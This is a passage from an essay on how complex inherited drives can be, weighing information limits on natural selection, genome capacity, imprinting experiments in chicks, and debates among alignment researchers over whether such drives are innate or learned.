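Here $k$ is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. The cost of selection, $C$, measures in bits how much selection changes individuals' chances of becoming parents. The angle brackets mean an average. If half the population fails to breed and the rest breed equally, $C$ is 1 bit. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to 20,000 bits per generation.

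The population size appears in the bound because each generation involves thousands of separate draws of a parent, and selection biases every draw. When selection on a variant is weak, these tiny biases can add up over many generations and change whether the variant spreads or disappears, which chance would otherwise decide. One bit of cost can then yield up to $M$ bits of information. Strong selection is much less efficient. In the extreme case, where only carriers of a new variant can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, and one bit of cost yields one bit of information. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden found stricter limits because their calculations left out chance.

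Hledík and colleagues give an example with a population of 10,000, a modest cost of 0.03 bits per generation and a million generations. Their bound allows 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. If the cost itself were the limit, as in the earlier work, the same selection could add at most 30,000 bits. They doubt that nearly 600 million bits accumulated this way, because some of the selection was probably strong and changes in the environment may have undone earlier gains. Still, their result means that Worden's limit is no longer a safe upper bound for sexually reproducing species.

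### Keeping what selection has built

A drive that has lasted for 300 million years has been exposed to mutation in every generation, so selection has to keep removing harmful variants to preserve it. Hledík and colleagues have no general bound on how much information a population can maintain, but they worked out some simple cases. If selection on a position is strong and $\mu$ is the mutation rate, each bit of cost maintains about

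$$\frac{\ln 2}{\mu}\ \text{bits, compared with up to}\ \frac{M}{\mu(1+4M\mu)}\ \text{bits if it is weak.}$$

They checked the formula for weak selection in a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 positions each, where every good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01. The population settled at a state with 88 bits of information, at a selection cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. That is about 71,000 bits maintained per bit of cost, close to the predicted 74,000. Strong selection at the same mutation rate would maintain about 1,400 bits per bit of cost. Without recombination, the population maintained less information at any given cost.

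For most species these formulas allow far more information than the genome can hold. With roughly human values of 10,000 breeding individuals and one mutation per 100 million DNA letters per generation, $M/\mu$ is a trillion. Harmful interactions between genes and strong selection on parts of a drive that an animal cannot live without would lower the figure. But mutation alone gives little reason to think that an old drive must have decayed into something simple.

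### A budget in two parts

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, so a cautious budget should start from a low one. Worden assumes, for illustration, that the nervous system gains 0.1 bits per generation, and estimates that animals with brains have existed for about 100 million generations. That gives 10 million bits. A lineage with shorter generations, averaging two years, might have had 250 million of them in the same half a billion years, and its nervous system could have gained 25 million bits.

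We can estimate how much of this total species share by dividing it at their last common ancestor. All of its descendants could inherit what it already had. Anything a lineage gained afterwards belongs to that lineage alone, unless another evolved the same thing separately. The table divides 250 million generations in two ways. The close relatives might be apes whose lineages split two million years ago, as those of chimpanzees and bonobos may have. At 20 years per generation, that is 100,000 generations since the split. The second division is a rough guess for a fish and a mammal.

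| Species compared | Generations before the last common ancestor | Ceiling on what they share | Generations since, in one lineage | Ceiling on that lineage's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives | 250 million | 25 million bits | 100,000 | 10,000 bits |
| Distant relatives | 150 million | 15 million bits | 100 million | 10 million bits |

The table partly supports the idea that a widely shared drive is simple. The more distant the species that share a drive, the older their last common ancestor, and the less time selection had to build what they all inherited. Lineages also lose inherited traits, so the part that survives in every species may be much smaller than what the ancestor had. Adding a jellyfish to the list would shrink the shared part further, since its ancestors separated from ours when nervous systems were new or had not yet appeared.

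But this applies only to the shared core. A herring that keeps its place in a shoal and a chimpanzee that grooms an ally may both have inherited some tendency to stay near their own kind. On this budget, the chimpanzee's ancestors could have added 10 million bits to their nervous systems since the two lineages split, and the herring's ancestors could have added more because their generations were shorter. So the drive could be complex in every living species that has it, even if the shared core is simple, and what fish and apes have in common may be only part of the ape's version.

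For close relatives the limits are reversed, so they could share a lot of complexity but could have added only a little since they split. Our ancestors' brains grew rapidly for about two million years, and Worden concludes that the design information added in that time must be tiny compared with what other primates already had. (He gives the period as 10,000 generations, but that would make each generation 200 years long.) His conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate. With a population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits, the general bound would allow 60 million bits in 100,000 generations, while the cautious budget allows 10,000 bits.

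Byrnes and Cannell both thought thousands of lines of pseudocode reasonable for the human reward function. If each line takes about 100 bits, 3,000 lines take 300,000 bits, just over 1% of the cautious estimate of 25 million bits. Selection could therefore have built a long list of inherited drives. But the same estimate allows only about 100 new lines in the last two million years, so nearly all of that list would have to be older than our genus. The 100 bits per line is a guess, and a line such as "react to an angry face" could need many more unless it can draw on something the animal learns.

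These ceilings can rule out claims that exceed them, but they don't estimate how complex a drive is. The budget assumes that the nervous system gained information at the full rate in every generation and never lost any. It also covers the whole nervous system, including the circuits for breathing, balance and vision, and we can't calculate from it what share went to any one drive. A drive that received 1% of the 25 million bits would have 250,000, and one that received a thousandth of a percent would have 250, barely more than the sea slug's egg-laying hormone. A lineage may also have kept a simple drive for 500 million years because it worked. Still, even at this cautious rate, the budget doesn't rule out a complex drive.

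### How much a genome holds

Measuring the selected information in a genome directly would be better. The obvious way is to find the positions where a change tends to reduce fitness and count two bits for each. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) starts with this method. The human genome would fill about 700 megabytes, and at least 7% of it is under this kind of selection. That 7% comes to 49 megabytes, or roughly 390 million bits, which is about as much as the text of 80 books.

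They then show why the count is unreliable. Suppose a bacterium has 5 million letters of DNA, and the effect of each letter depends on all the others. In a standard model, a population that starts from a random sequence and gains one beneficial mutation at a time needs only about 17 mutations to reach a point where no single change would help. Any change at any position is then harmful, so the count gives 10 million bits, although selection has altered only about one letter in 300,000. If the letters did not interact, selection would have to change about three-quarters of them to reach that point, and the count would be roughly right.

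Peck and Waxman propose to ask instead how rare it is to be this fit. If there are $\Omega$ possible types of organism and $Q$ of them are at least as fit as the one in question, their measure is always within 4 bits of

$$\log_2\frac{\Omega}{Q}$$

An animal fitter than all but one in every 1,024 possible types would score about 10 bits on this measure. Biologists could in principle apply it to traits without knowing the genes behind them, so it would suit drives. But they would need to know how an enormous number of possible animals would fare, including many that have never existed.

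Counting positions can also underestimate complexity. Hledík and colleagues point out that stretches of DNA with no detectable selection could together hold a lot of information about traits that depend on many genes, with a small fraction of a bit at each position. So a biologist who finds only three strongly conserved genes behind a drive cannot conclude that they contain most of its genetic complexity.

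### Fitting a brain into a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has about 10 billion neurons, and that a list of their connections would take at least $10^{15}$ bits. That is at least 100,000 times what the genome can hold, a mismatch they call the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table of which connects to which takes about 90,000 bits, well within the 200 million its genome could hold.

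Since the human genome cannot list the brain's connections, it has to contain rules for growing them. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to the compressed middle layer of certain neural networks, which holds a short code from which the rest of the network can generate a full picture. On this view the genome sets conditions under which cells organise themselves, much of it through physics and chemistry, rather than describing the finished animal. A brain can therefore be far more complex than its genome, so we cannot infer the complexity of one from that of the other.

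Shuvaev and colleagues tested how short such rules could be. They used a large artificial neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one to represent its genome. The small network receives labels for two neurons in the large network and returns the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce its connections, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle many times (500 for handwritten digits). They then measured how well the rebuilt network performed before any further training.

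| Task | Compression | Result before further training | Ordinary network after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting photographs into 10 categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | – |
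| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | – |

Guessing would classify 10% of the digits and photographs correctly. At the highest compression, 613 numbers replaced about 636,000. At 32 bits each, the 613 numbers take about 20,000 bits, only twice the cautious budget for a lineage over 100,000 generations. So even a small number of added bits could specify a useful inborn ability.

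The experiment shows that compact descriptions of these abilities exist, but not that evolution could find them at any particular speed. The training passes what the large network learned back to its "genome", whereas animals cannot write what they learn into their DNA. The compact rules were also sometimes narrow. With the rules for digits, the network learned to recognise clothes somewhat more slowly than without them.

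Reusing parts saves even more information. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to tell whether a stream of ones and zeros had an odd or even number of ones among its last few digits. To remember more digits, a network added another copy of the same module. The number of trained values grew in proportion to the number of digits when the researchers trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed nearly constant when a small generator network produced those connections. Each new module still had to learn its own output connections. A brain might grow in a similar way by repeating circuits it already has, and Worden thinks this explains most of the increase in human brain size.

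The genome's limited size may constrain drives less than the rest of the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports Byrnes's rough estimate that 96% of the human brain learns its contents from scratch. In his account, the drives come from the remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits the genome largely specifies. If he is right, the genome could describe those circuits in some detail, because it doesn't need to describe what the cortex will learn.

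### Getting there in steps

Even with a budget and a large enough genome, selection may not be able to build a complex drive. Worden's example showed that 40 bits are very unlikely to come together at once, so such a drive needs a series of intermediate forms that selection can preserve.

In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues studied how selection builds complexity using digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The first organisms could only copy themselves. The researchers gave organisms extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations, with more time for harder ones. The hardest, called "equals", compares two numbers digit by digit. The shortest version the researchers could write by hand took 19 instructions from a set of 26. Specifying all 19 exactly would take about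 89 bits, though many other programs can do the same job.

"Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50, which received rewards only for "equals" and not for any of the simpler operations, it never evolved. The successful populations took different routes, some through mutations that were harmful when they arose, so no particular sequence of steps was necessary. But some simpler operations had to be rewarded along the way, so two drives that need the same number of bits could differ greatly in how likely they are to evolve.

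Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger (1994) made a related calculation for the eye. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent layer and a dark one. In their model, the patch sinks into a pit, the opening narrows and a lens forms, and each change sharpens the image slightly. They divided this transformation into 1,829 steps, each changing a length or other measurement by 1%, for a combined change of about 80 million-fold. They deliberately assumed weak selection, which would change a measurement by 0.005% per generation, and found that the eye would evolve in fewer than 364,000 generations. At 0.1 bits per generation, selection could add about 36,000 bits in that time.

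This work was a calculation about shape, although people sometimes describe it as a computer simulation of evolution. It left out the genes, the nerves that carry the image and the brain that uses it. It also depended on an unusual advantage of studying eyes: we can use optics to calculate how much each small change in shape improves the image. A similar calculation for the drive to seek company might run from tolerating neighbours, to staying near them, to preferring particular ones. We can easily imagine that each stage was useful, but there is no agreed scale for measuring a 1% change in how much an animal wants company.

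## Telling an inherited drive from a learned strategy

The estimates so far assume that animals inherit the drive. But species may also behave alike because similar learners in similar environments find the same useful strategy. Rats, cats and monkeys will all press a lever for food, and nobody thinks they inherited a drive to press levers. Selection had to produce their hunger and their ability to learn, but it added no information specific to lever-pressing. If animals learn to seek company or allies in the same way, finding this behaviour in many species mainly shows that company and allies are useful in many places.

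### A general motive for control

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell says he thinks a general preference for keeping options open explains much of social life. He calls this preference empowerment, since more options mean more control over the future, and argues that the desires for power, knowledge, influence and even fun all follow from it. An animal can't plan for offspring it will have years from now, but control helps with nearly any long-term goal, so an animal that preferred situations with more options would tend to do well.

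Klyubin and colleagues gave empowerment a mathematical definition in 2005. Let $A$ be the actions an animal could take over the next few moments and $S$ the state of the world afterwards. Then its empowerment is

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much the actions reveal about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions. If every action has a certain result, $E$ is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the animal can reach. A cat that can get to eight different places has 3 bits of empowerment, while a cat pinned under a dog has almost none. (Klyubin's original version used what the agent senses in place of $S$. Cannell prefers states of the world, because an agent could otherwise get a high score by sitting in front of a mirror.)

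Artificial agents that maximise approximations of this quantity move to the centres of rooms, escape predators in simple grid worlds and learn to run and hop. In a group, much of an agent's control over the future depends on what others do, so influencing them becomes useful even without a separate drive for influence.

*Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) describes a related experiment in which artificial agents driven by curiosity, with no reward for company, developed collective behaviour when they grew up in groups. They could also become attached to an object they saw early on, but only if their learning stopped after an initial period. Otherwise they kept looking for unpredictable experiences. An animal that worked this way would still have to inherit something that ends the learning period, so a general motive like curiosity may not be enough to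 produce attachment.

Byrnes replied to Cannell in the discussion of *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He distinguished behaviour that comes from an innate drive from behaviour that individuals learn through experience or work out by reasoning and from others. He then listed five kinds of evidence for a drive:

1. A young or simple animal does the thing before it could have learned that it pays. Baby mice flee from an approaching bird-like shape the first time they see one.
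2. The benefit comes too late for trial and error. Young animals that play-fight may become better fighters, but only much later.
3. Genetic differences between individuals go with differences in how much they do it.
4. Individuals do it even where it brings no control, as when people feel anger towards fictional characters.
5. It comes with specific involuntary reactions, or a particular brain chemical reliably sets it off.

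Cannell accepted the mouse example but not the one about play. He argued that a motive for control serves to secure delayed benefits, since an animal can value having options now without knowing what it will use them for. His own dog and cat chased each other about equally at first. The cat then learned that it nearly always lost the wrestling matches, and it began running away or ambushing the dog from places where it could escape. He granted that something else must explain why both animals held back from hurting each other when they played.

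The main disagreement is over whether a newborn could tell what will give it control. Byrnes pointed out that arm-flapping is equally useless to newborn bats and newborn humans, yet only the bats do it. Cannell replied that the two have very different arms, and that a general learner in a bat's body would end up flapping. A simulation could help settle this if it gave both bodies the same motive and started from only what a newborn can sense and do. Cannell also argues that one general motive is simpler than a separate drive for each situation. That is true, but natural selection seems to have been able to produce many drives, so simplicity alone is weak evidence for a general motive.

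### Testing where a behaviour comes from

The oldest test is to raise an animal without the experience it would need to learn the behaviour. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses data from chicks that hatched in darkness and grew up alone in chambers with a screen at each end. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one rocking on a screen. Given a choice between that object and a blank screen, they then spent 88% of their time near the object, and every chick preferred it. They had never met another animal, so they could not have learned that company is useful.

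Even so, such a result doesn't establish a drive for company. The same researchers simulated the chicks' upbringing with 312 artificial agents rewarded only for novelty, and 37% of them also came to prefer the object. The strongest evidence that chicks have something more specific than a drive for novelty is that every chick came to prefer the object. Experience can also begin before birth. Gilbert Gottlieb found that mallard ducklings no longer reliably preferred a mallard mother's call to a chicken's if he muted them in the egg and kept them apart, so that they heard neither themselves nor their siblings.

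Cross-fostering, in which researchers move newborns to other parents, can separate the effects of ancestry from those of upbringing. Some rat mothers lick and groom their pups much more than others, and their daughters tend to do the same. Darlene Francis, Michael Meaney and colleagues (1999) swapped pups between the two kinds of mother, moving no more than 2 of the 12 pups in a litter to avoid disturbing the mothers' behaviour. The daughters grew up to lick their own pups about as much as their foster mothers had licked them.

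All of these mothers licked their pups, and the experiment explained only why some did it more than others, so it doesn't show that rats learn to care for their young. Cross-fostering also usually starts at birth, which may be too late to separate the effects of genes from those of the womb. In 2003 Francis and a different team transferred mouse embryos of a bold strain into mothers of a timid one. The mice became timid only if a timid mother both carried and raised them. An experimenter who had swapped the pups only after birth would have seen them stay bold and wrongly attributed this to their genes.

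A third approach is to spoil the outcome that the behaviour supposedly serves. If a rat presses a lever only to get sugar, it should press less once it no longer wants sugar. Christopher Adams (1982) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unappealing to some of the rats by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. He then tested the rats on the lever without giving any pellets. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less if the pellets had been paired with the drug, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much either way.

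With enough practice, a learned strategy can become a habit that an animal continues even after the outcome loses its value, so the habit can be mistaken for an inherited drive. An inherited drive can also be mistaken for a learned strategy, since hunger is inherited and yet a full rat stops seeking food. For social behaviour, it is also hard to know which outcome to devalue. A monkey that still seeks company when it has plenty of food may be seeking warmth or safety.

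Researchers can also make the behaviour counterproductive. Wayne Hershberger (1986) built a runway for chicks in which a food cup moved away twice as far as the chick walked towards it. If the chick walked away, the cup followed and caught up with it. The chicks kept chasing the cup and did not learn to walk away from it.

The chicks' behaviour looks like an inherited tendency to approach food, but approaching food had also worked for them everywhere else. Byrnes acknowledges this gap in such evidence, since an animal might learn that a behaviour usually works but be unable to learn the exceptions. An animal's earlier rewards also matter, because animals rewarded only occasionally tend to persist longer once the rewards stop.

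Inherited detectors sometimes respond to the wrong thing. In Western Australia, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz (1983) noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, like the females, and had small bumps that reflected light in a similar way. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted males within half an hour. In all, they saw six beetles mount the bottles. The males presumably had no earlier experience that would have taught them to mate with bottles.

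Learned strategies, like inherited drives, can be aimed at the wrong target. A dog that has learned to beg from its owner may beg from a visitor who never feeds it. Such an error is better evidence of an inherited drive if nothing in the animal's past could explain it, which is usually harder to establish for a dog or a person than for a beetle. Sometimes the wrong target is just the best one available, as it may be for an animal that grows up alone.

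The last test is whether everyone makes an expression without learning or intending it. David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham compared more than 4,800 photographs of sighted and blind judo athletes at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Athletes blind from birth could not have copied anyone's face, yet they used nearly the same facial muscles as the sighted athletes when they won or lost.

This is good evidence that people inherit the expressions, but weaker evidence that they inherit the drive behind them. Winners smile when they receive a judo medal, even though people don't inherit a drive to win judo medals. An expression also doesn't always match the feeling. At the medal ceremonies, 85% of the silver medallists who had just lost their final produced a social smile, which uses the mouth but not the muscles around the eyes.

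Combining the tests helps because they fail in different ways. A habit can persist after its outcome loses value, but it can't appear in an animal that never had the chance to practise it. If a newborn shows a behaviour the first time it sees the trigger, and the behaviour persists when it brings neither food nor safety, it would be much harder to explain as a learned strategy than a behaviour that passes only one test.

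### Whether genes can refer to a learned concept

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that genes cannot directly create certain drives, such as the fear of death. People learn what death is, and the brain stores the concept in a pattern of connections that differs from one person to the next. Genes shape the brain before this learning happens. To make the thought of death frightening, they would have to wire a fear circuit to the neurons that will later represent death, but they cannot specify which neurons those will be. Turner compared this to the difficulty of finding the concept "tree" inside a trained neural network, especially if one had to say where it would be before training began.

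He applied the same reasoning to thoughts about one's family, being cheated, and whether someone ranks higher than oneself. Sensory information is different because it arrives along nerves whose position is predictable, so genes could build a detector for cute faces that takes input from the eye and triggers a reward.

Turner argued that people who are blind from birth still care about other people despite having a very different layout of brain functions, so their caring can't depend on a circuit that detects the concept of a person in its usual location. This was his answer to the possible objection that concepts develop in roughly the same place in everyone. He at one point put the chance that genes have access to several thoughts of this sort at about 8%, but later lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's criticism of the concept of instinct. Lehrman pointed to evidence that pecking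 in chicks, which Lorenz had treated as innate, develops out of movements the embryo makes in the egg.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to this argument in *The heritability of human values*, writing that genes never need to locate a finished adaptation. A mutation changes how an animal develops, and if the result works better, the mutation spreads. If genes had to have information about the design of the adult body to build it, they couldn't build a heart or a retina either. He also argued that jumping spiders' extra eyes, which detect predators coming from behind, already encode a fear of death in a functional sense.

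Turner agreed that selection has made animals good at avoiding death, but made the narrower claim that genes can't specify a circuit that becomes active only when someone thinks about death. The spider's eyes don't count against this claim, because they respond to something the spider sees. The comparison with the heart is also weaker than it looks, because a heart develops in much the same way in every member of a species, whereas a child may form the concept of death at four or at eight, and cultures may divide up the concept differently. But Miller is right that our failure to imagine a mechanism is poor evidence that there isn't one.

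Miller also objected that human values are heritable, which he argued would be unexpected if people inherited only a few crude rewards and learned everything else. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation among individuals that is associated with genetic differences between them. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, in which the average heritability was 49%. He put the figure for political values at about 40%.

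Turner's collaborator Quintin Pope replied that he would have guessed about 50% for most traits, including values, and that their theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. Cannell made a similar point about influence within groups. Genes could set how curious a child is relative to how much it wants control, and the child's ambitions would then be heritable even if it had learned them all.

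Heritability can also mislead in the other direction. People inherit a body plan with two legs, but most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero. An inherited drive that everyone has at full strength would also have a heritability close to zero, so I would give Byrnes's third kind of evidence less weight than his first.

In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Byrnes takes a position between Turner and Miller. He agrees with Turner that genes could not plausibly connect a fear circuit to the specific temporal lobe neurons that will one day represent death. But he thinks genes can influence learned values indirectly. For example, someone might inherit a reward function that makes authoritarian ideas appealing, but adopt those ideas only after coming across them, perhaps as an adult. He says this could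 explain why the heritability of many traits rises with age.

His "learning system" is the part of the brain that learns from scratch, including the cortex. His "steering system" is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates the drives, and it sends the learning system rewards and corrections. Each system processes sensory input separately. The visual cortex can learn to recognise one particular tree, while the superior colliculus can respond only to patterns that mattered to many generations of ancestors. On this account, an inherited detector can train a learned concept, so it doesn't have to find one.

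### How a crude cue produces a precise target

Filial imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching and follows it, is the best-understood case of this kind. Byrnes suggests how it might work in his scheme, though he presents this as a plausible sketch and not as a review of the evidence:

1. The genome sets up a connection from the learning system to the steering system, and reserves it for the signal "this is my mother".
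2. During a few hours after hatching, a visual area in the steering system looks for anything roughly mother-like.
3. When it finds something, it sends a correction, which adjusts the learning system so that whatever the chick is now looking at produces a strong signal on the reserved connection.
4. After this period the corrections stop, and the learned response stays as it is.
5. The steering system rewards the chick for staying close to whatever produces the signal.

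This gets around Turner's difficulty. The genome doesn't need to specify which neurons will represent the mother, only where their combined signal will arrive.

Experiments on chicks support the division between a crude cue and later learning. Chicks that have never seen anything approach some objects more readily than others. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes experiments in which researchers took apart a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor, and showed chicks the pieces. The chicks responded to features of the head and neck, and later work narrowed these to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. They also approached a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, a predator. According to *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks hatched in darkness prefer moving dots that trace the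 motion of a living animal, even when that animal is a cat.

Even these preferences need some experience to appear. McCabe notes that the preference for heads appears only after a mild trigger, such as handling or exposure to light. The trigger carries no information about what a hen looks like, so the chick can't be learning the preference from it. But an experimenter who kept chicks completely undisturbed might wrongly conclude that they had not inherited the preference.

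As little as 15 minutes of exposure can give a chick a lasting preference for a conspicuous object, according to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, and the preference is stronger for the kinds of object chicks already tend to approach. In one experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks saw a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure they pressed to see the new colour, and after an hour they pressed to see the familiar one. The early interest in small differences may help a chick learn what its mother looks like from several sides. Chicks don't inherit a tendency to press pedals, so the pressing also shows that seeing the object had become a reward in its own right.

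Damage to one part of the forebrain abolished trained chicks' preference for artificial objects such as coloured boxes, but only weakened the preference of chicks trained with a stuffed jungle fowl. Those chicks could apparently still respond to its head and neck without remembering the fowl. This suggests that responding to these features and learning a preference depend on different circuits.

What chicks learn can be surprisingly precise. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, raised ten chicks that saw only three images of a single object in their first week, with viewing angles within 30 degrees of one another. In the second week, each chick had 189 trials in which it could approach that object or an unfamiliar one of similar size and colour. The familiar object appeared from 27 ranges of angles, most of them new, while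 the unfamiliar one always appeared from the angles the chicks were used to. A chick that simply matched images would often have chosen wrongly. Despite having so few images to learn from, the chicks spent more time with the right object on 59% of trials, modestly above the 50% expected by chance.

Pak and colleagues found that 87% of chicks given a fuller view of the object recognised it from new angles. Only 5% of the artificial agents did, and 21% preferred the unfamiliar object because it looked more like what they had seen before. Similar artificial visual systems can learn to recognise objects from the same views, so the agents may have done badly because of their motivation or how they moved and explored.

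Cannell cited imprinting as evidence that evolution has already solved Turner's problem. A crude detector only has to pick out roughly the right thing at the right time, and learning supplies the detail. Turner answered that imprinting starts from something the chick can see, so it doesn't show that genes can refer to a concept with no visible sign. For example, he could not think of an inherited cue that would reliably teach a person to recognise cheating. This seems to me the strongest part of his argument, though it applies to fewer drives than he suggests, because animals can detect company, mates and rivals by sight, sound or smell. Byrnes and Cannell also doubt that people inherit a fear of death as a concept. Cannell thinks people fear death once they understand it because it would leave them with no options.

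Imprinting also supports a point Miller borrows from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that genes can leave out any information the environment reliably supplies. A chick doesn't need an inherited description of its mother if the first large moving thing with a face that it sees is nearly always its mother. An observer who saw a grown chick pick its mother out of a group of hens might credit it with a far more detailed drive than it inherited.

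Still, the inherited part may contain more than one crude cue. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, report that newly hatched chicks approach red objects and large objects. Other studies have found that chicks are drawn to objects that start moving by themselves, change speed, or point in the direction they are moving. But *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* found no preference for slow movement. Researchers don't yet know how many of these cues lead to attachment, since some may just help chicks find prey. If most of them do lead to attachment, even a chick's drive to follow its mother has several inherited parts, each simple to specify.

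## Testing whether one internal variable explains several behaviours

Even if a chick's drive to follow its mother has several inherited parts, they could all affect one internal state. That state might control both how fast the chick runs to her and how loudly it calls when she is gone. Psychologists call such an unobserved quantity an intervening variable, because it comes between several causes and several behaviours. In the 1950s they used hungry and thirsty rats to work out ways to test for one.

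### Three causes and three measures of thirst

The American psychologist Neal Miller used thirst as his main example. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food, or putting salt solution into its stomach. The experimenter can then measure how much water the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before the rat refuses it.

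If three causes each affect three measures separately, a full account needs nine links. If every cause instead acts on thirst, and thirst acts on every measure, it needs only six. In general, $m$ causes and $n$ measures need $m \times n$ direct links, or $m + n$ links through one variable. With two causes and two measures, both accounts need four links, so the variable does not reduce the number. With five of each, it reduces 25 links to 10.

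The one-variable account is simpler, but that doesn't show that rats have such a variable. The account also makes a stricter prediction, that if two treatments make rats drink the same amount, they will have equal effects on lever-pressing and on tolerance for quinine, since it holds that all three depend only on thirst. If one treatment makes rats drink more than another does, the account also rules out its making them press less.

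In the simplest version, treatment $i$ produces an amount of thirst $a_i$, and measure $j$ rises by $b_j$ for each unit of thirst. The change in the measure is then

$$r_{ij} = a_i b_j$$

The numbers below are invented, and show how much each measure rises above its level in untreated rats.

| Treatment | Extra water drunk (ml) | Extra lever presses per minute | Extra quinine tolerated (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
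| A day without water | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Dry food | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Salt solution | 6 | 15 | 9 |

One variable fits this table exactly. The treatments produce 4, 2 and 3 units of thirst, and each unit adds 2 ml of water, 5 presses and 3 units of quinine. Now suppose the salt solution had a different effect:

| Treatment | Extra water drunk (ml) | Extra lever presses per minute | Extra quinine tolerated (units) |
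|---|---|---|---|
| A day without water | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Dry food | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Salt solution | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Rats given salt drink more than rats kept without water, but they press less and tolerate less quinine. No single variable can produce this reversal if every measure rises with thirst. Two variables can produce it if the salt causes 2 units of thirst and raises a second variable that adds 6 ml to drinking and affects nothing else. This account needs eight links, which is still one fewer than the direct account.

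Thirst has more than one cause inside the body. Rhesus monkeys start drinking when the concentration of their blood plasma rises by about 2.3%. A day without water raises it by 5.8% and also lowers blood volume. When researchers restored the concentration before letting the monkeys drink, intake fell by 85%, so the raised concentration caused most of the drinking in this case. But rats that have lost blood volume come to want salt as well as water. An experimenter who measured only their interest in plain water could miss this difference and conclude that there is one kind of thirst.

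The variable also differs from the body's need. As *Miller, Neal Elgar* explains, Miller and Hobart Mowrer reserved the word "drive" for needs that an animal can detect. A rat in a box filling with carbon monoxide needs to escape, but it can't detect the gas, so the need doesn't motivate it.

### When the measures disagree

Miller found that the amount rats ate stopped rising after about 30 hours without food, but three other measures of hunger (stomach contractions, lever-pressing and tolerance for quinine) kept rising up to 54 hours. A single variable could still explain all four measures, because hunger might keep rising after the rats reached the limit of what they could eat at one meal.

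Another experiment is harder to explain with one variable. In 1950 Miller, Clark Bailey and James Stevenson damaged part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, in some rats. These rats ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but they worked less for it and gave up sooner when it contained quinine. This is a reversal like the one in the second table. At least one of the measures must depend on something besides hunger, such as how good the food tastes or how the rat responds to effort. Researchers who had measured only eating would have concluded that the damage made the rats hungrier.

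Healthy animals, too, can choose one reward over another yet work no harder for it. According to *Sucrose reinforcement thresholds for hungry, thirsty, and non-deprived rats*, thirsty rats prefer sugar solution to water when they can taste both briefly, but earlier studies found that they press a lever no more for sugar solution than for water. In the paper's own experiment, nine rats pressed a lever for water and for sugar solution in alternating periods. When hungry, they responded to weaker solutions than when they had been eating normally, and when thirsty, they did not prefer sugar solution to water.

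Behavioural measures of a drive sometimes disagree because of learning, which is no reason to add another drive. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets and then tested them when they were full. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets while full. The other rats were just as full, but apparently had not learned that the pellets were worth less to them in that state. Young (1949) found that new feeding preferences tended to form according to the body's needs, but established ones could persist when those needs changed. An experimenter can therefore overlook a need because the animal keeps choosing its usual food.

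### Lorenz's reservoirs and Hinde's objections

In 1950, Konrad Lorenz proposed a mechanical model of drives in which each instinctive behaviour has its own reservoir, which slowly fills with what he called action-specific energy. A suitable stimulus opens a valve, the energy drains out as behaviour, and the behaviour stops when the reservoir is empty. The model explains why an animal that has not performed a behaviour for a long time often responds to weaker stimuli. If the pressure gets high enough, the animal may perform the behaviour with no stimulus. Lorenz described a tame starling that went through the motions of hunting, catching and swallowing insects when none were present.

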